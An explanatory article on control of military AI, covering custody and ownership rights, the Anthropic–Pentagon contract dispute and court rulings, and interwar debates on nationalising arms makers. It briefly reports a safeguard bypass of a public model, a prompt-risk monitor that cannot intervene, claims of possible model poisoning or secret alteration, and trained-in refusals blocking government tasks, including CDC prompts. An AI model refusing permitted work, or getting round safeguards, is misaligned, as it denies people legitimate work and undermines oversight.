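# Who should control military AI: state custody or private ownership

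## What custody, ownership and control mean for a military AI system

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for work ranging from filling in travel forms to choosing targets. Much of it now relies on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and other people use to build many separate applications. Private companies train and own these models and decide when to replace them, and the armed forces pay to use them.

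That arrangement has started an argument about who should control military AI. Some people favour state custody, under which the state physically holds the technology and decides who has access to it, even if a company built it. Others favour private ownership, under which a company owns the model and the means to build the next one, and sells or licenses its use. Most of the evidence is American, because the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has signed up most of the leading US developers and has fought one of them in court.

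In practice, several parties each control part of a military AI system, and who controls which part changes as the model moves from the company that trained it to the officer who uses it. Both sides of the debate tend to talk about control as something one party has and the other lacks.

### From the developer to the officer

The best-documented route is that of Claude, the model family of the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's early 2026 decision to blacklist it, and the suit put many technical details on the public record. Most of the details below come from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

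It starts with training. The developer runs enormous quantities of data through a network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever has a copy of the weights, and enough computing power, can run the model. At this stage the developer can change anything it likes, including what the model will and won't do when a user asks. The US government has little say here. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day window in which developers can show officials a model before release, but it rejected any system of licences, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

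The next step is a version for government. Anthropic's is called Claude Gov, and the Pentagon has used it since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which is one party's account, describes it as built on feedback from national security agencies and less likely to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic had not set out to restrict the agency, but the commercial product had limits designed for civilian use, which shows why a government version matters.

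Claude Gov, the adapted version, also lacks the commercial Claude's real-time safeguards, which detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. It has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect the model's behaviour.

The copy then goes onto servers cleared for government data, usually those of a commercial cloud company. The Pentagon grades these servers by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model Anthropic offers before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

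Once the copy of its model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The Pentagon argued otherwise when it blacklisted the company, but its lawyers later backed away from that argument in court. The customer, however, can cut the model off. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

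The evidence in the case concerned the developer, but other private companies are involved too. Whoever runs the servers can stop them. Google makes a leading model and also runs a large cloud business, so what is true of Anthropic may not be true of Google. The Cairo Review calls cloud providers possible "quasi-regulators" of advanced AI, and an account that includes only the state and the developer does seem to leave out the cloud provider.

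Officers usually use an AI model as part of a larger system built by a contractor. Claude reached classified work partly through Palantir, a data-analysis company that announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business in November 2024. Palantir's main product for the US military, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. An integrator like Palantir decides which data a model receives, which tools it can operate and what appears on the screen, and it can replace one model with another. It may also be the developer's actual customer. The supplier's usage policy, its contractual rules on what customers may do with its model, bound the Pentagon's platform partners, who had agreed to it.

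The last party is the officer, who types a request and decides what to do with the answer. Orders, law and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons limit the officer. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The District Court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer used Claude in a way the policy forbids, the model might still refuse because of its training, but Anthropic would have no direct way of knowing and no technical means of stopping the officer.

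So the developer has nearly all the power before delivery and almost none afterwards. But its training choices remain in the weights, and the customer can only probe for them from outside, by giving the model realistic prompts and comparing its answers with baselines and with what people would say. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, which suggests that the risk is common to all of them.

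A deployed model also becomes outdated because it is static. Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company patches a program; it has to train a new model to replace it. A military that falls out with its supplier may therefore still have a working system but no claim on the next one. A copy of the weights doesn't include later models or support from the supplier's engineers. When the Pentagon moved to drop Claude, Anthropic offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition, with continuing support from its engineers.

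### Five rights

It is more useful to split control into five rights than to ask who has it.

- Ownership is legal title to the model. In practice it comes with the staff, data and know-how for making the next one.
- Physical custody is possession of a copy of the weights.
- Use authority is the right to decide what people may use the system for.
- Release authority is the right to decide whether, when and to whom to make a model available.
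- The right to alter is the right to change the weights themselves, as opposed to giving the model new instructions or connecting it to new tools.

People most often confuse custody with use authority. Different parties can hold them, even within one government. The United States at first kept its atomic bombs with a civilian agency, while the president decided whether to use them. With Claude, the two were divided between the state and a company. The copy was on government-cleared servers, where Anthropic could not reach it, but a contract still ruled out two kinds of use. A person using a chatbot over the internet has some say over its use but no custody.

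Much also depends on whether the weights are closed or open. Developers of closed models share the weights only with chosen hosts and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. The table compares both with two older kinds of military technology.

| Right | Nuclear bomb | Purchased fighter jet | Closed model on a classified cloud | Downloaded open-weight model |
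|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state | The buying state | The developer | The developer, which licenses it to the public |
| Physical custody | The state | The buying state | The cloud host, on government-cleared servers; the developer keeps the original | Anyone with a copy |
| Use authority | The head of state or government | The buying state, within any export conditions | In dispute: the state, within whatever limits the contract sets | Whoever runs the copy, within a licence that is hard to enforce |
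| Release authority | The state | The maker and its government, through export licences | The developer, under growing state pressure | Nobody, once the weights are out |
| Right to alter | State laboratories, often with contractors running them | Mostly the maker, which holds the design data and software | The developer | Whoever holds the copy |

Armed forces today buy AI more as they buy jets than as they acquire nuclear bombs, though the bomb is the more common comparison. An air force that buys a jet owns it and keeps it on its own airfield, but still depends on the manufacturer for software and upgrades. Any conditions on the jet's use normally come from the exporting government. It is less familiar for a company to sell a system to its own government and forbid certain uses, and most of the controversy is about these company-imposed limits.

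Release is the least settled of the five rights. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the restriction unjustified. Press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had reported the problem. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised by companies, intelligence agencies and the White House, and concludes that the contest is now about authority and no longer about ownership. The claim about authority is well supported, but dismissing ownership goes too far, because the owner still decides what to train next and none of the other four rights lets a government order a new model.

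An open-weight model appears to solve most of these problems for a defence ministry, which can download it, run it on its own machines, retrain it and ignore the developer from then on. But everybody else can do the same, including adversaries, and the developer still chooses whether to publish a successor. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, asked why the department had picked a company that had yet to release a model to the public.

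Custody of weights is also of little use without machines to run them on. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the department has asked Congress to fund "sovereign" data centres, which the government would own and contractors would operate.

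### How much the Pentagon already relies on commercial models

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out tasks rather than only answering questions, for national security missions that the department did not name. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so spending under the four agreements could total anywhere from very little to $800 million. The same year, the department raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract alone to more than $1 billion.

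User numbers show the department's move to commercial models more clearly than spending does. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, Mazol said at the same conference. They used "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere, so the state did have modest models of its own. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for its roughly 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of them had used it by September 2026, and that around half a million did so almost every day. Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), published two days after Mazol spoke, gives a higher figure from another official statement. The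 two figures are hard to reconcile, but both mean that more than half of the workforce has used the portal.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live there on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. Claude was supposed to join them, but the contract dispute prevented it.

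GenAI.mil is mostly for office work. The military relies more deeply on AI on the classified side, where Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The war with Iran drove much of that growth. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Wider licensing for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

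The eight agreements of May 2026 extend commercial AI further into those networks. Four model developers (Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA and three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) are to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The department says that using several suppliers keeps it from depending on any one of them. Warren complained in July that it had released almost nothing else about the terms. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell who holds use authority over these systems or whether all eight companies agreed to the same terms.

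### Three positions

Supporters of state custody want the government to hold a military AI system's weights on machines it controls and to decide who can access them, much as it does with nuclear weapons. Some also want it to own the companies that develop these systems.

The Pentagon's current leadership would leave ownership of AI systems with the companies and give the state full authority over their use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.

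Anthropic holds that a company may own a model, sell it to the military and still refuse particular uses. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. But the company would not supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

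## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began over contract wording in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From 4 December until 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed those emails and found the private talks consistently respectful.

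### From the January directive to the lawsuits

On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position, "any lawful use", a rule for every supplier. In the same passage he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and newspapers began to report the disagreement.

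Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems on security grounds. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

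Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive for the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would prevent a company that sells boots to the Army from buying a Claude subscription for its accounts department.

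Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the next day. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published on 4 March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei also told staff that the government disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for backing AI regulation.

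The formal paperwork came after the public orders. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The 180-day removal order followed on 5 March according to the California court, or on 6 March according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

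### What Anthropic would not permit

The two limits were on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The second covers weapons that can complete an attack without a person. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives the example of a system that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve seems to fall outside the ban. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon also allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

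Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. An email of 15 January described the proposed limits as based on Anthropic's knowledge of its own models and how they fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. By this reasoning, a more reliable model could eventually remove the objection.

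The objection to surveillance was different, because better performance by the AI might make the problem worse. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Claude might also gather more information about Americans than the person using it had intended. If the law does not cover such surveillance, a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not rule it out. This is probably the clearest reason the "any lawful use" clause could not settle the disagreement.

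Anthropic also gave a reason largely unrelated to technical limits, saying that selling Claude without restrictions it considered essential would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company.

### Why the Pentagon rejected a supplier's limits

Hegseth objected mainly to who set the limits. In his 27 February post, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump complained in his own post that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. This reasoning applies to any limit that a supplier adds to those in law, however sensible.

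In his memorandum, Michael also raised the practical concern that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's point has some force, because a supplier that alone can grant exceptions does have a veto, even if only over two uses.

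The other grievance was that, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a real operation when speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Nobody has established whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the ethics of the mission. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The memorandum nevertheless cited the episode, alongside Anthropic's statements to the press, as evidence of a "hostile posture".

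### Why there were two lawsuits

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic (Mayer Brown, 2026). Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that foreign intelligence services and other hostile actors would tamper with military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the second law, so Anthropic had to contest that exclusion there. It challenged everything else in San Francisco.

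| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
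| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" matters here because an American company that states its terms openly is hard to fit into a law about adversaries. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

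### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the § 3252 designations of 27 February and 3 March, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

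Lin's final ruling on 27 August examined the government's motives in more depth. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without them. Its lawyers argued that it would have, because Anthropic's refusal of the contract term created the same risk whether or not Amodei spoke to the press.

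Lin rejected that argument for two reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years. In that time the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern. Second, the government had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed danger, so refusing it could hardly explain the designation. At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

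The designation also did not meet the terms of § 3252. Lin read the law as covering covert sabotage, which does not include arguing openly over a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of them. Regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

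The government also weakened its case by retreating from its claim about Anthropic's access to deployed models. Michael told the court on 17 March that the company might interfere during an operation, but a week later he described only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were warning of "model poisoning". Lin thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext, especially as officials had continued to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model with the company. That seems a fair inference, since Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and Michael's justification was dated the following Monday.

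Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without prior notice. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. But the company lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

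### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect.

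The court's refusal did not settle whether the exclusion was lawful. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk under § 4713 and how urgent a threat must be to justify shortened procedures. The court expedited the case and heard argument on 19 May.

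On 25 September, the panel ruled on the merits in No. 26-1049, with Katsas and Rao upholding the exclusion and Henderson dissenting. Katsas's majority opinion relied on the fact, which Anthropic did not dispute, that the company trains restrictions into Claude. For example, Anthropic has blocked help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles for balancing helpfulness against harm. The majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. It added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

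The majority called this "ample support" for finding a risk covered by § 4713. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority said it was up to the president and the defence secretary to weigh that danger against the dangers of an unrestricted model, in a passage quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

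The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department thought essential, not for its support of AI regulation. On due process, it found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Lin had held that notice had to come before the decision because the government had shown no urgency.

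Lin reviewed the president's order and the ban on contractors, which reached far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion. The rulings still conflict in part, because Hegseth made both formal designations on 3 March after the same falling-out, and the courts drew different conclusions about why he made them.

The majority's strongest point is that a commander needs to know a model will perform a lawful task, and a developer that trains refusals into its product makes that harder to guarantee. However, other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government had already conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than those models. Anthropic differed mainly in its refusal of the clause and the argument over the operation. Whether those facts amount to a supply chain risk depends on how broadly one reads the word "manipulate".

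In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Anthropic makes a related argument in its 13 October petition for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires.

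### What the courts decided and what remains open

The § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. The Pentagon has said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude again, but the ruling does not require them to.

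The full D.C. Circuit had not acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the 2–1 vote and the novel legal questions make a rehearing plausible.

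For now, the government can refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, and neither court questioned that. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can also exclude an American supplier on security grounds if the supplier's built-in restrictions and refusal of an essential term give the government reason to doubt that the product will perform. Lin's ruling bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it, and from ordering military contractors to boycott the company in their private business.

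In both lawsuits, the judges were deciding what the state may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not who should own or control the technology. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, or whether existing law protects Americans well enough from surveillance with AI. The government never asked for ownership of Claude, and no ruling required Anthropic to supply a model without restrictions.

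## The case for state custody

Supporters of state custody usually start from nuclear weapons. No company may own an atomic bomb and tell the president where he can drop it. They see no reason to give a company that power over an AI system that could matter as much in a war. Few of them set out the whole argument, but at its strongest it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies can do harm on the scale of a war.
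2. States have kept those technologies out of private hands.
3. State possession is a main reason why private actors have not misused them.
4. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is becoming such a technology.
5. Only a state answers to the public for the use of force.
6. The state should therefore hold frontier AI, at least in its military forms.

Few people would dispute that some weapons can do harm on the scale of war, or that states have kept nuclear weapons for themselves. Showing that state possession prevented private misuse is much harder, because the extreme difficulty and expense of making a nuclear bomb could also explain why such misuse has not happened.

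The claim about frontier AI is a forecast, and most of the argument depends on it. If AI turns out to be more like radar than like the bomb, states can buy it from companies as they buy radar. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the United States could not tolerate a private company whose power rivalled that of its armed forces. But he concedes, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful". Officials have begun to act as if the forecast were coming true. According to The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb*, they ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US persons from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order is evidence of what officials feared, which may differ from what the models can do.

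The claim about accountability is mainly the moral one that whoever directs the use of force should answer to the public for it. It also assumes that the state does answer to the public. That is truer of a democracy than of a dictatorship, so the claim gives Chinese citizens little reason to want their government to hold frontier AI.

Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, reaches a similar conclusion with less reliance on history. He argues that a state must keep a monopoly on force, because a state that private forces can defeat can no longer make laws or defend the country. AI executives expect their models to become as powerful as nuclear weapons, which no private company may possess. Smith therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect any government, elected or not, to leave frontier AI alone. This is partly a prediction about how states behave, and a government's likely wish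 to seize something does not by itself justify seizing it. Smith wants AI companies to submit to the state's authority, but he does not call for the state to take them over. He also asks why it does not regulate AI agents as it regulates weapons.

### Different reasons and different remedies

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies without paying their owners, in order to break the owners' power. He would have it use the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic for a very different purpose. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Forever Wars, he hoped that state control might even move the AI and surveillance industry away from military work.

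That essay also admits that the act may not allow outright nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman's alternative was to wait until the companies needed a bailout, when the government could dictate contract rates close to confiscation or put the companies into receivership. This plan depends on a financial crash, which may not happen.

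Robert Maginnis, who spent decades in the Pentagon, makes the plainest demand for state ownership on military grounds. In a Fox News column after the February 2026 blacklisting, he wrote that the government must own "core military algorithms" and not lease them. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb under government direction, as a precedent. He also wants Congress to restrict AI surveillance of Americans and require human control over lethal force. These limits are close to the two Anthropic sought, but he objects to a company setting them. It is unclear whether "algorithms" means the foundation model or the targeting software that contractors build around it. The state could own the targeting software and still depend on a private company for the model.

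In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, a former US Army major general, argues that the Pentagon is renting closed models that it cannot inspect, while companies control their training, testing and development. A change in company policy could therefore disrupt a military system. Dees wants open-source models that the United States and its closest allies can "control, audit, and deploy", which the government might develop itself or with trusted research institutions. He does not propose nationalisation, and says the answer is "not to abandon the private sector".

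Dees is asking for custody of the models and the right to alter them, without ownership of the companies. He does not resolve who should have access to the open weights. If they are truly open, China can use them too, and Dees himself warns that China is already adapting open models for military use. If only allies may have them, they are open only to the governments that use them. Dees also argues that America builds its own ships, but private shipyards build the Navy's new ships, so the comparison suggests close supervision of contractors more than state production.

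*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, an essay in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, is mainly concerned with legitimacy. It argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and is accountable to them, while a company exists mainly to compete and earn a return. The essay sums up the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". It accepts this as defensible for now but expects the arrangement to fail as AI becomes part of all security and civil life. It also warns that a company with a small lead could use its models to build better ones until nobody could catch up.

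The Strategist quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence. Its essay treats nationalisation as a serious possibility but suggests only new kinds of partnership between companies and the state.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and documentary director, calls the American-led nuclear order "remarkably successful" and credits alliances, the US nuclear umbrella, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control agreements with the Soviet Union and export controls. Most of these are arrangements between states, and a country could join them whether its weapons factories were public or private, so his use of nuclear history supports state custody less than it might seem to.

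Ferguson thinks the components of AI weapons, including chips, drone designs and open-source models, have already spread too widely for anyone to control them fully, and he does not propose state custody of AI. If he is right, a government could secure its own best models and still fail to keep dangerous AI out of private hands. He discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI startups, so he has a financial interest in how governments treat the industry.

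Another proposal has little to do with war. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call for public ownership so that the models can serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Of these writers, only they and Ackerman would have the state take over existing AI companies.

### The interwar debate about private arms makers

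After the First World War, governments argued over whether private companies should make weapons. Article 8 of the League of Nations' founding treaty, published in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, called private arms manufacture "open to grave objections". It required the League's Council to advise on preventing the "evil effects" while considering the needs of members that could not make their own weapons. Similar needs would arise with AI, because few countries could train a frontier model of their own.

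*The Private Manufacture of Arms and its "Evil Effects" under International Law* (Arms Control Law, 2012) points out that the article did not oblige anyone to ban private manufacture and that its drafters never spelled out the evil effects. They probably had in mind companies that pushed states towards war for profit. In December 1926 the Council appointed a commission to write a convention on the subject, and the commission had produced a draft by 1930, according to the British foreign secretary's report to Parliament (Hansard, 1930). The convention never came into force. By 1933 the drafters were proposing the same rules for private and state factories, so they no longer treated private ownership as a special problem.

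The US Senate began its own inquiry in 1934, under Senator Gerald Nye. According to the Press Association's *Munition Makers*, the committee's seven members all agreed that arms companies routinely bribed officials, obstructed disarmament and played countries against one another to frighten them into buying more. The members split four to three, however, on what to do about these practices.

In the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), the majority proposed that the government own enough plants to build all its warships and make its armour plate, shells, gun forgings, powder and small arms. The majority believed that companies easily evaded regulation. It also argued that controlling their foreign sales would in effect mean controlling their management, which could not work under private ownership. The government already built half of its naval vessels, so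 the proposal was less radical than it sounds. The committee found that navy yards had built cruisers for about $2.1 million less than private yards in 1927.

The three dissenters expected towns with government arms plants to lobby for full production regardless of the country's needs, which would encourage armament. They also feared that the military would have too few private factories to call on in a war. They preferred "rigid and conclusive" control to nationalisation. Congress did not adopt the majority's plan, and the inquiry's main legacy was the neutrality laws of the 1930s.

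Even the committee's majority exempted aircraft, although the industry depended almost entirely on government orders and indirect subsidies. The majority reasoned that aircraft and engines were "still rapidly developing arts", unlike the more standardised goods it wanted the state to make. By that reasoning, it would probably have exempted AI. The committee also found that almost no American munitions company made only military goods. General Motors and du Pont were among the big military suppliers that mostly served civilians, according to the *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936). AI companies similarly adapt their military models from general-purpose ones.

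France went furthest. In July 1936 the Chamber of Deputies voted 484 to 85 for a bill from the new left-wing Popular Front government to nationalise arms manufacture, according to Time. The Spectator's *The Private Manufacture of Arms* (1936) explained that the state would take over companies that made only arms, partly nationalise those that also made other goods, and pay compensation in every case. The New Zealand Herald's *French Armaments* (1936) reported that the government was expected to nationalise 12 works, including those of Schneider and Renault.

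The French air ministry had good reason to want more power over its suppliers. It had tried, with little success, to persuade them to put their factories in places less exposed to attack. According to a British official note, *French Armament Factories*, 70 per cent of the factories were still in exposed areas. The air minister then used the new law to start nationalising airframe manufacturers.

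There is little good evidence on the results of nationalisation. HistClo, an amateur history site, says the government set up six large aircraft companies but that this did not significantly improve production. It also blames strikes, a shorter working week and a failure to adopt mass production, so it is hard to know how much difference state ownership made.

Britain considered a state monopoly on arms making and rejected it. A minister told Parliament that a Royal Commission had found the idea undesirable (Hansard, 1936). The commissioners did want greater state control of private arms makers, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*.

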